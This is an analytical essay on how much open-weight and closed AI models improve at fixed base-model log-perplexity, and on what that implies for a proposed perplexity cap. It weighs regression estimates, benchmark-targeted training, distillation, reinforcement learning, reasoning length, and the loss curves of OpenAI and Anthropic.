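A straight line would underestimate the scores of the models with the lowest log-perplexity. These are presumably recent large models, while small, weak models came out throughout the 18 months, so the regression would attribute some of the shortfall to time. This would make g, and the 52%, too high.

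An R² of 0.90 does not rule out either problem. Release date and log-perplexity are correlated, so a wrong equation can predict ECI well and still misestimate the effect of each. Ivanov doesn't report whether he tried a curve or let g vary with perplexity. With 19 models he could add one such term at most, and its error bars would be wide.

### Training aimed at benchmarks

Developers know most of the tests behind ECI. Cloutier and colleagues write that developers can easily raise scores on public benchmarks by building reinforcement learning environments that closely resemble the test tasks. Training of this kind raises ECI without changing the base model's perplexity, so its whole effect goes into g. It raises the frontier trend too, but by the same number of points on a larger total. If 2 points a year of both rates came from such training, the share of real progress at fixed perplexity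 would be

(6.9 − 2) / (13.3 − 2) = 43%

Nobody knows whether 2 is about right. In the SemiAnalysis comparison, Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a composite of four agent benchmarks, but the firm's staff preferred Fable for daily work. Cloutier and colleagues attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and largely to the difference between benchmarks and real work. On ECI, Kimi K3 is about 5 points behind Fable 5. ECI draws on more tests, so it is probably harder to inflate, though it can still be inflated.

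Zhang and colleagues looked for a cruder form of the problem, contamination, in which test questions end up in the training data. They compared scores on two sets of mathematics problems: MATH-500, which came out before all the models they compared, and AIME 2025, which came out before only some of them. If those later models had been trained on the AIME questions, they should have scored higher on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predicted. Across 90 models, the difference was in that direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and Zhang and colleagues do not rule out a modest effect.

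Their test works well for leaked questions, but it would miss most training on lookalike tasks, because practice on competition problems raises both scores. Ivanov's ablations don't address this, since changing the text used to measure perplexity doesn't change the ECI scores. A better test would repeat the regression with scores on new, private tasks written after all 19 models came out.

### Distillation from closed models

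In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Open-weight developers can distill closed models, whose base models have been improving. The curves that OpenAI and Kaplan published both show pretraining loss falling over time. An open model from 2026 could therefore have a better teacher than one from 2025 with the same log-perplexity. Ivanov's regression includes the open model's perplexity but not the teacher's, so the benefit of a better teacher appears as progress at fixed perplexity.

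The figure of 6.9 points a year correctly describes what happened to open-weight models, but it would be too high as a forecast if every leading developer were under a cap. The closed developers' base models would then stop improving too, and open developers would lose the part of their gains that comes from better pretraining elsewhere.

If 3 of the 6.9 points come from better teachers, and half of the teachers' improvement comes from their own pretraining, a universal cap would remove 1.5 points a year. The other 1.5 points from teachers could continue, because closed developers could still improve their post-training. That would leave 5.4 points a year, or 41% of the open-weight trend.

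It is hard to establish from outside how much of open developers' progress comes from distillation. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading lab makes an advance, others work out how to reproduce it, and distillation speeds up the process. By their measure, an updated R1 caught up with OpenAI's o1-preview in 8.5 months. In the later agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in 6. Open developers would be expected to catch up faster if distillation were becoming more effective, but the speedup could also come from copied methods. Copying a method doesn't depend on the leading lab's base model in the same way, so that part of the gain could continue under a cap.

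Looking at one lab alone, as Ivanov did, doesn't solve this, because that lab's later models would also have had better teachers. Adding teacher strength to the regression wouldn't work either. The best closed models have improved at a nearly constant rate, so teacher strength and release date are almost the same variable. A more promising approach would be to compare open models of similar date and perplexity whose developers relied on distillation to different degrees. That would require developers to disclose where their training data came from.

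### Is perplexity the right thing to hold fixed?

The regression treats two base models with equal log-perplexity as equally strong, an assumption researchers have questioned. Early scaling laws predicted pretraining loss from compute, and a series of papers from 2024 and 2025 examined how well loss and compute also predict benchmark scores. In a review of that work, Zhang and colleagues report that performance often follows simple trends under controlled conditions, but that the link is noisier and varies by benchmark among models with different data, architectures and evaluation methods. Some researchers responded by predicting in two stages, first loss from compute and then benchmark scores from loss.

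Kaplan still calls loss "an excellent research tool" and says it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Ivanov's equation fits well, which supports this for open-weight models, at least across a large range of sizes. Among models of nearly equal strength, the same scatter would make log-perplexity look like a much worse predictor.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a theoretical paper from January 2026, shows that a model can have low perplexity on text it gets wrong. The paper studies how a Transformer, the standard design for language models, copies strings of zeros and ones. Under assumptions that cover most current designs, if the model can copy some infinitely long string with complete certainty, there must be other long strings that it copies incorrectly while its log-perplexity on them approaches zero.

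The proof relies on the fact that changing one bit in a very long input barely changes the model's predictions. The model still reproduces the original string and gets the changed bit wrong, but the error has little effect on an average over so many tokens. Giving the correct token a probability of 1% at one position out of 1,000 adds less than 0.005 to log-perplexity. The paper finds the predicted pattern in a small Transformer and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

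The paper also shows that overconfidence can make log-perplexity rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose model A answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 80%. Its log-perplexity is 0.50. Model B is right 85% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 97%, so its log-perplexity is 0.55. B is more accurate but scores worse, because log-perplexity heavily penalizes confident wrong answers.

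The link between perplexity and accuracy depends heavily on whether the test data resemble the training data. One of the paper's experiments tracked a Transformer as it learned to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. On strings of the lengths used in training, lower log-perplexity went with higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94. On much longer strings, the correlation was +0.31, so the versions with lower log-perplexity tended to be less accurate.

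Ivanov's measurements are closer to the first case. His texts are new but broadly similar in kind to the pretraining text, and he averages over whole datasets, where one odd string makes no difference. The theorem shows that equal perplexity does not guarantee equal ability, but it does not show that the relationship between perplexity and ability fails for ordinary base models.

A change over time in what log-perplexity measures would distort the figure more. If developers now put more exam questions and worked solutions into the last part of pretraining, newer base models could be better at solving problems than their scores on web text suggest, which would raise g. The higher g would still be right for predicting the effects of a cap on web-text perplexity, since the cap would permit those gains, but it would be wrong to credit them to post-training.

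The estimate of g could also be too low, because all of Ivanov's test text is recent and some of it was presumably written by AI. Newer open models, especially those trained on the outputs of closed ones, may predict such text unusually well without being more capable, which would make their base models look stronger than they are. The ablations provide some reassurance, since web text and code give similar results even though they probably contain different amounts of AI writing.

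The figure also depends on which abilities the index measures. Zhang and colleagues found that the best scores at a given amount of compute hardly changed over time on four of their six benchmarks. The exceptions were MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. The leaderboard behind their data scores the four stable benchmarks by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers. The model can't reason before answering, so these scores miss much of what reasoning models gained from post-training. They are therefore weaker evidence against a gain of 6.9 points a year than they seem.

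But knowledge seems to depend more on the base model. For the latest period they studied, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the best models with 13 billion parameters could reach 94% on MATH Level 5 but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. ECI gives more weight to mathematics and reasoning, where post-training helps most. An index that gave more weight to factual knowledge would probably put the share below 52%.

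## What makes a model more capable when its base model's perplexity stays the same?

After pretraining, a developer can train a model further and give it more time and better tools to work with. None of this changes the base model's log-perplexity, because post-training changes only a copy of the model. The copy often gets slightly worse at predicting ordinary web pages, since the developer has trained it to write like an assistant.

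### Fine-tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on worked solutions uses the same loss as pretraining. The developer adjusts the parameters so that, given a problem, the model assigns more probability to each token of a good solution. This often changes how the model approaches problems more than it changes the model's knowledge. Suppose a base model gets 70% of problems right when it works step by step and 20% when it answers at once. If it works step by step only 10% of the time, it scores 25% overall. If fine-tuning raises that 10% to 90%, the score rises to 65%, even though the model's accuracy with each method is unchanged.

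Distillation does the same with a stronger model's solutions. In its January 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek compared distillation with RL on a single base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. RL alone brought it to 47% on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition. Fine-tuning on R1's solutions instead brought it to 72.6%. R1 has about 20 times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-32B, so the distilled model's gain at fixed perplexity depended on a much larger base model.

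RL needs no teacher. Kaplan writes that this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. In a common version for tasks with checkable answers, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, say 16, and a program scores each one 1 or 0. Every attempt then gets an "advantage":

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

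If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the successes more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from the problem because there is no success to reinforce. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, while one that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 1.6% chance.

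RL is also a slow way to learn. A pass-or-fail result gives at most one bit of information, even if the attempt took thousands of tokens, while pretraining corrects the model at every token. Toby Ord estimates that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information as pretraining from each unit of computation.

### Longer reasoning and better tools

Each token a model writes depends on everything before it, including its own earlier reasoning, so a model with room to reason can record intermediate results, correct mistakes and try other approaches. Epoch AI scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, with different limits on its reasoning but the same parameters.

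| Reasoning tokens allowed | ECI |
|---|---|
| None | 136.2 |
| 16,000 | 138.2 |
| 32,000 | 139.0 |
| 64,000 | 139.1 |

The 3-point gain from the first row to the last equals about five months of progress at Ivanov's rate of 6.9 points a year. Most of the gain comes from the first 16,000 tokens. Doubling the limit from 32,000 to 64,000 adds almost nothing, perhaps because the model seldom uses the whole allowance. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months later, gained 4.4 points from a limit of 32,000. Better post-training may have taught the later model to use its thinking time more effectively, though two models are too few to establish that.

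Further gains take increasing amounts of computation. Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) points out that OpenAI's chart for o1, its first reasoning model, has a logarithmic computation axis, so the straight line on the chart means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the computation by the same factor. Running a model hundreds or thousands of times and keeping the best answer gives a similar curve. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, the most expensive setting of OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 a task, for work that an untrained person would do for $3.

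However, Ord estimates that the cost of reasoning falls roughly fourfold each year, based on Epoch AI's estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year and that computation gets 1.4 times cheaper. At that rate, a fixed budget would buy 100 times as much reasoning after a little over three years. A perplexity cap would not prevent this, because a developer could keep log-perplexity the same, make the base model smaller and cheaper to run, and spend the savings on longer chains of thought.

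Tools also make a model more capable. A model that is bad at long multiplication can write a line of code and read the result. Agent software lets a model search, keep notes, and rerun a program until the errors are gone. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo real software problems to fix. It solved 1.3% when it had to write the fix from a set of retrieved files, and 12.5% when it could browse the code, edit it and run tests.

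Developers now train models with RL inside such software, so it is hard to tell how much of a gain comes from the tools and how much from the training. Ivanov's 6.9 points include these gains only where the benchmarks behind ECI allow tools.

### Where does pretraining end?

Many developers add a stage, often called mid-training, between pretraining and post-training. They continue next-token prediction but switch to selected material, such as long documents, code, mathematics and sometimes worked solutions. The result still counts as a base model.

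In August 2025, DeepSeek trained the base model of DeepSeek-V3 on roughly 840 billion more tokens, mainly so that it could handle long documents, and published the result as the base model of V3.1. DeepSeek had originally trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the extra training was about 6% of the original. Someone measuring perplexity could reasonably choose either base model.

The choice of text also matters, since extra training on worked solutions may barely change perplexity on web pages. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which matching the pretraining data to the target tasks improved results significantly. Under a cap, a developer would have good reason to measure its base model early and call all later training post-training.

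### One base model, months apart

Other open-weight models besides R1 and its May 2025 update share a base, or appear to. The scores below come from a table Epoch AI published around the end of 2025, so those for the two R1 models differ slightly from the September 2026 scores given earlier.

| Earlier model | Later model | ECI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 | 139.3 to 141.7 | 2.4 |
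| Qwen3-235B-A22B, April 2025 | Thinking version, July 2025 | 139.3 to 145.3 | 5.9 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct, July 2025 | K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 140.4 to 145.1 | 4.7 |

Only the DeepSeek pair definitely shares a base model. When DeepSeek released R1-0528, it wrote that the model still used the V3 base from December 2024 and that the company had put more computation into post-training. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 70% to 87.5%, but average reasoning length also nearly doubled, from 12,000 to 23,000 tokens per question.

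Alibaba described the July Qwen3 release as the product of three months spent scaling up the April model's thinking. The unchanged name and size suggest that the two models share a base, though there may have been some mid-training. The April model can answer with or without thinking, and Epoch AI does not state which mode it scored. If thinking was off, some of the 5.9-point gain came from turning it on. The two Kimi models also appear to share a base, but that comparison certainly includes the effect of adding thinking, because K2 Instruct does not write a long chain of thought.

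The uncertainty intervals overlap for the two R1 models but barely miss overlapping for the Qwen and Kimi pairs, so the Qwen and Kimi gains are less likely to be due to chance.

DeepSeek built three models on the same V3 base. In the Epoch AI scores behind the Claude figures above, which use a slightly different calibration, the original V3 chat model (December 2024) scored 132.3, the March 2025 update scored 136.2, and R1-0528 (May 2025) scored 139.6. Post-training and longer reasoning therefore added 7.3 points in five months, slightly more than Ivanov's trend adds in a year.

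Extrapolating from these gains would be a mistake. Part of the 7.3 points came from turning a chat model into a reasoning model, which a developer can do only once for each base. Ivanov's sample excludes that step because it contains only reasoning models. Labs also tend to publish an update when it is clearly better, and the easiest improvements are probably still available in the first months after a new base model appears. If the Qwen pair's gain continued at the same pace, it would amount to nearly 25 points a year, almost twice the rate of the open-weight frontier.

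### How much comes from thinking longer?

In October 2025, Ord tried to separate the effect of RL from the effect of longer reasoning. He first compared a base model with the reasoning model made from it, keeping their answers the same length. The reasoning model did better, and he treats that difference as the direct effect of RL. He then let the reasoning model write much longer chains of thought, about 30 times as long in his main example, and this second gain was considerably larger than the first. In his view, RL mattered mostly because it taught models to use long chains of thought productively.

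He also compared how the two kinds of gain scale. On OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much inference compute raised accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. He estimates that a tenfold increase in RL compute improves performance about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute.

RL still looked like good value at first, because developers were using so little of it. Increasing RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute makes the whole training run only 9% more expensive. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the run 5.5 times as expensive. A chart xAI showed for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached that point. If Ord is right, scaling RL will soon cost too much for its direct gains to continue at the old pace, and developers under a cap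 would rely increasingly on inference.

Critics of this analysis reply that public comparisons cannot cleanly separate the two effects, because companies often change the base model, the post-training and the test settings between releases. OpenAI's o1 charts also had no numbers on the compute axes. A proper test would apply several amounts of RL to one base model, measure each version at the same token limits, and repeat this for later generations.

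Even then, the split would depend on the order in which one adds things up. Consider invented scores for one base model:

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 20% | 22% |
| After RL | 30% | 60% |

Ord's method counts the gain from RL first, which attributes 10 percentage points to RL and the next 30 to longer reasoning. Counting longer reasoning first would attribute 2 points to longer reasoning and 38 to RL. Neither split is wrong, because 28 of the 40 points require both.

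Developers can also turn gains from inference into gains from training. They let a model reason at length, keep the answers that a program can verify, and fine-tune the model to reach them in fewer steps. The next version then gets the benefit with less inference compute. This is the main reason to doubt that Ord's ratios will hold for long. Open-weight models improved steadily up to July 2026, but that doesn't prove him wrong, because their developers may have had more low-compute RL left to do.

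Ivanov's regression doesn't hold the length of reasoning fixed either. If newer models reason for longer, that accounts for part of his 6.9 points. Adding the average number of tokens per answer to the regression would give a rough estimate of how much, although 19 models are few for estimating the effect of another variable.

### Which abilities improve most?

Zhang and colleagues found that, at a given amount of pretraining compute, performance rose most clearly over time in mathematics. They also found that base models scored close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge, but far behind them on hard competition mathematics and following instructions. The leaderboard's scoring exaggerates this contrast because it rules out written reasoning on MMLU-Pro. Still, the pattern makes sense, because practice at solving problems won't teach a model a fact it has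 never seen.

Their estimates for the best models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro over the period their data covers. Not all of that rise came from post-training, because the comparison held model size fixed but not pretraining, and developers now train small models on far more text. Larger models still scored higher on both tests in the latest period, with the clearer gap on MMLU-Pro.

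One of Zhang and colleagues' results supports Pachocki's view. Base models trained with more compute sometimes scored lower than those trained with less, but the best scores after post-training rose much more consistently with pretraining compute. A base model's test scores are therefore a poor guide to how capable a developer can make it, and the scale of its pretraining is a better one. They measured compute, not perplexity, but the result is what we would expect if a model's potential comes from pretraining.

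### Does RL create abilities or bring them out?

The best-known evidence for Pachocki's view that post-training mostly harnesses what pretraining supplies is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), by Yue, Chen and colleagues. They gave base models and their RL-trained versions many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

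pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually passed them with dozens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

In an invented example, the base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. RL raises the first to 90% but reduces the second to zero, because training concentrates the model on approaches that usually work. On a single attempt, the average rises from 16% to 45%. Over 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the RL-trained model solves only the first. RL has made the model much more useful, even though it solves no problem that the base model couldn't.

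Lucky guesses account for part of the base models' success. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. But Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and found valid solutions among the successes, and they saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing is much harder. They also found that distillation, unlike RL, could extend what a model could solve, presumably because the teacher supplied approaches the student lacked.

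Other experiments have found new abilities after RL. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual and on a wider variety of tasks. It learned to solve some logic puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. In mathematics, where it was already strong, the training often did little or nothing to widen the range of problems it could solve. The starting model had already been distilled from R1, so the experiment did not test RL on a plain base model.

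Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue tried to reconcile such results in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They trained small models from scratch on artificial reasoning problems, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. RL increased the number of problems the models solved within 128 attempts only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL tasks were difficult for the model but not out of reach.

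This seems the most plausible account, and simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts, too rarely for RL to learn much from it. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model solves the hard problem 35% of the time. For anyone worried about what the model can do, that ability is new, though one could call it elicitation because every step was already within the model's ability. RL can go further in at least some domains, since DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go from random play, with no human games. But language is a much larger domain, and most tasks have no rules that a computer can check so easily.

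### Why a ceiling would matter

If Pachocki is right, the gains that Ivanov measured should slow as models approach the ceiling set by a fixed base. Suppose the ceiling were 14 points above today's models and developers closed half of the remaining gap each year. Models would gain 7 points in the first year, 3.5 in the second and 1.75 in the third. Over Ivanov's 18 months, they would gain about 9 points, compared with a little over 10 at a steady 6.9 a year. His data cannot distinguish slowing gains of this kind from steady ones.

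Even if RL has a ceiling, a search tool can still supply facts that the base model never learned, and a stronger teacher model can supply new methods. The ceiling would also offer little reassurance if it were above the level of a superhuman AI researcher, which Larsen and colleagues think today's base models might already allow.

### Old base models can improve late

People keep finding better ways to use existing base models. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had released five months earlier, on just 1,000 reasoning traces from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At inference, when the model was about to stop thinking, they could add the word "Wait" to make it continue. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 56.7%, or from 8 to 17 of the 30 questions.

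Developers could apply the same recipe to much larger models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. When Meta released it in July 2024, nobody outside the leading labs had a public recipe or good reasoning traces for turning it into a reasoning model. By February 2025, both were available for very little money, so any evaluation at release would have missed what the model could be trained to do seven months later.

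Fine-tuning of this kind depends heavily on what the base model already knows. A thousand examples can teach a format and a habit of checking one's work, but little of the mathematics. The jump on AIME is therefore good evidence for elicitation, and it supports Pachocki's case for tracking base models, because perplexity may indicate abilities that nobody has yet drawn out. It also means that a base model that complies with a limit today can become more capable later without more pretraining. If the developer has published the model's parameters, anyone with a better fine-tuning method can improve it, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

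## Do OpenAI's and Anthropic's models show the same pattern?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have also improved at fixed log-perplexity, and in the published examples they improved more than twice as fast as the 6.9 points a year that Ivanov found. But the size of the effect varies too much between companies and years for a single percentage to describe it. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025 came without much better base models. Since early 2026 its base models have improved quickly, and the share of progress made at fixed log-perplexity has probably fallen.

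OpenAI's loss curve was already public when Ivanov wrote, but Anthropic published its own four days after his post.

### Models with equal log-perplexity

In that publication, Kaplan compares log-perplexity with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). AECI has a similar scale to ECI but isn't identical to it. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Jiqizhixin), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), transcribed the values from his charts.

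| Model | Released | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |

"Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the common name for Anthropic's second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two companies measured log-perplexity on different text, so Claude's lower numbers don't mean that Anthropic had better base models. The three Sonnets have such close values that they may well share a base model, and so may GPT-4o and o1, though equal log-perplexity doesn't prove it.

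AECI rose 10.5 points in the eight months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about 15 points a year. It rose 22 points in the eleven months between GPT-4o and o3, or about 24 points a year. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites the same GPT-4o and o3 scores and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning (RL).

GPT-4.5's base model is clearly better than o3's at predicting text, but o3, released seven weeks later, scores 12 points higher. A limit of 0.89 in early 2025 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

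GPT-4.5 is also evidence that pretraining matters. It scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and both models answer without a long chain of thought. Some of that lead presumably comes from nine more months of work on post-training, but some must come from the better base model. A reasoning model built on GPT-4.5 would have been a good test of how gains from pretraining and post-training combine.

### Why the rates are higher than 6.9

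Most of the difference arises because Ivanov's estimate leaves out the gain from switching to reasoning models. All of his models are reasoning models, while both groups begin with a model that doesn't write out long reasoning and end with one that does. Splitting each group into steps makes this visible for Anthropic.

| Step | Gain in AECI | Months | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 to 3.6 Sonnet | 2.9 | 4 | about 9 |
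| Claude 3.6 to 3.7 Sonnet | 7.6 | 4 | about 22 |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 15.5 | 7 | about 26 |
| o1 to o3 | 6.5 | 4 | about 20 |

Claude 3.7 was Anthropic's first model with extended reasoning. The step before it was between two models that answered directly, and the rate for that step is close to Ivanov's.

The explanation works less well for OpenAI. Both o1 and o3 are reasoning models, and AECI still rose about 20 points a year between them. RL was probably most productive in those months, when developers were still spending little on it.

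The yearly rate also depends on the choice of index. On the public ECI, Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, a gain of 4.4 points in four months, or about 13 a year instead of 20. The public index puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, and Epoch scores Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 136.2 without reasoning and 139.1 at its longest reasoning setting. That is a gain of about 9 points a year without reasoning and 13 with it.

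On the index Ivanov used, closed models at equal log-perplexity gained roughly 9 to 13 points a year in 2024 and early 2025. That range is above his estimate of 6.9, and its lower end is about level with the top of his confidence interval.

These figures are not estimates for closed models in general, because Kaplan chose the groups to illustrate a weakness of log-perplexity as a limit, and groups that gained little would not have illustrated it. Each rate also depends on two or three scores a few months apart, so an error of 1.5 points in a four-month gain changes the yearly rate by 4.5 points.

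### OpenAI's base models since early 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published values. Log-perplexity falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

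Even 0.022 a year overstates pretraining progress after GPT-4. The first line starts at GPT-3.5, and the largest early fall, from about 0.99 to 0.91, came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Over the 25 months from GPT-4 to o3, the value fell only to 0.902, or about 0.004 a year.

Mowshowitz dates the recovery to GPT-5.3. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761 and an unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732. METR's fit doesn't include the unreleased model, so the steep line doesn't depend on it.

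OpenAI's models don't seem to have started improving much faster in 2026, as they should have if log-perplexity tracked capability closely. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4 on AECI, a gain of 27.4 points over o3 in 19 months. That is about 17 points a year, compared with 24 a year between GPT-4o and o3. According to Techkoll, METR finds no break at the corresponding time in ECI or in its own capability index, MCI.

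A simple identity helps to see what could be going on:

yearly gain = (points per unit of log-perplexity × yearly fall in log-perplexity) + gain at fixed log-perplexity

Suppose OpenAI's models gained 14 points a year before 2026, and 1 of those points came from better base models. The other 13, or 93%, were gained at fixed log-perplexity. If base models now improve seven times as fast, and each unit of improvement adds as many points as before, they contribute 7 points a year. If the total is still 14, the share gained at fixed log-perplexity falls to 50%.

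That reading requires gains from other sources to have slowed just as pretraining sped up. In a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest how this could have happened. They think models also differ in how effectively they use many output tokens. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while log-perplexity hardly changes, because ECI and MCI let models write as much as they need. OpenAI's models have differed over time in the balance between this skill and log-perplexity.

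Kinniment and colleagues' hypothesis fits the step from GPT-4o to o3 well, since the base model barely changed while the use of long reasoning improved enormously. It would also explain why a large improvement in base models in 2026 produced no break, if models were by then improving more slowly at using extra tokens. They offer it as a possible explanation in a type of note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its research reports. A direct test would run OpenAI's models from each year at the same set of token limits and compare how much each model gains as the limit rises.

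The other possibility is that a given fall in log-perplexity now adds fewer points than it used to. If GPT-4.5's whole 10-point lead over GPT-4o came from its base model, a fall of 0.028 added 10 points. At that rate, the fall from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have added 50 points, nearly twice the actual gain of 27 points from all sources. So either much of GPT-4.5's lead came from something other than its base model, or later falls of the same size added fewer points. At a third of the GPT-4.5 rate, better base models would account for about 17 of the 27 points, and roughly 40% of the gain would have come at fixed log-perplexity.

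The 40% is only an illustration, because nobody outside OpenAI can estimate the rate well from a handful of models. But the conclusion that the share fell is fairly robust, since it could have stayed near 100% only if a large improvement in prediction had added almost nothing to what the models can do.

### Delayed work on pretraining

A plausible explanation for the bend in the curve in early 2026 is that OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and then caught up. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, criticised METR's analysis for omitting this explanation. According to gw, it is widely known that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model internally named Spud arrived around March 2026, close to the bend, and Greg Brockman described it as two years of research bearing fruit at once.

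The timing of later models also fits. gw infers a gap of five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI had time for another, larger run. It could also use computing power that had built up while its pretraining was stuck. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat.

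This explanation seems right as a starting point. It accounts for both the flat years and the steep fall without assuming a sudden change in how fast researchers make discoveries. Anthropic's curve offers some support, since METR notes that Anthropic's log-perplexity kept falling while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

If gw is right, the trend of 0.156 a year can't be extrapolated very far, because OpenAI can use two years of accumulated improvements only once. After that, the fall would slow, and the share of progress made at fixed log-perplexity might rise again. Pachocki, by contrast, thinks fundamental advances in pretraining could come in quick succession as early as 2027, which would lower the share further.

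### Could the shape of the curve be an artefact?

Toby Ord worries that it could. Mowshowitz, who reports the concern, doubts it but accepts that it is possible. He notes that OpenAI admits it held out only a small amount of data. A small sample of code from one company can favour some models for reasons that have little to do with general ability.

One such reason is that recent training emphasizes code. Ivanov addressed this for open-weight models by comparing web text and code, and his result makes the problem less likely at OpenAI but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI's held-out text comes from its own codebase. If later models trained on more code in the company's style, or on code from the same tools, they would predict that text better without being much better at anything else.

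The tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, is another possible source of error. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer tends to use fewer tokens for the same text, which raises the loss per token. If it used 5% fewer on OpenAI's code, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's score of 0.904 would then be a real improvement of about 6%, most of which wouldn't appear on the graph.

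This kind of error would make the share at fixed log-perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-4o look too high. It wouldn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 if they all use the newer tokenizer. It also wouldn't produce the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again, this time to one that splits text into more pieces.

OpenAI could resolve most of this by publishing log-perplexity per byte for the same 13 models on recent web text as well as code. If the break remained, Ord's concern would be much weaker.

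### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's base models improved more steadily. In Jiqizhixin's transcription, log-perplexity falls from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, stands at 0.237. That is still only about 0.022 a year since April. (Jiqizhixin's article places the release in September, but Anthropic launched the model in November.)

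The acceleration appears in data that include Anthropic's unreleased models. Its best internal model in November was at 0.225, which implies a fall of 0.043 a year since April, about twice the earlier rate. METR also finds that Anthropic's log-perplexity seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's.

Anthropic's models kept improving at almost constant log-perplexity. Fable 5, from June 2026, and Fable 5.1, from August, differ by only 0.002 in log-perplexity, but AECI rose from 169.9 to 174.6. That is about 28 points a year, though a rate based on two months could easily be far off. An internal model from August scored 175.8 at a log-perplexity of 0.238, and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 in November at nearly the same log-perplexity, which gives about 14 points a year.

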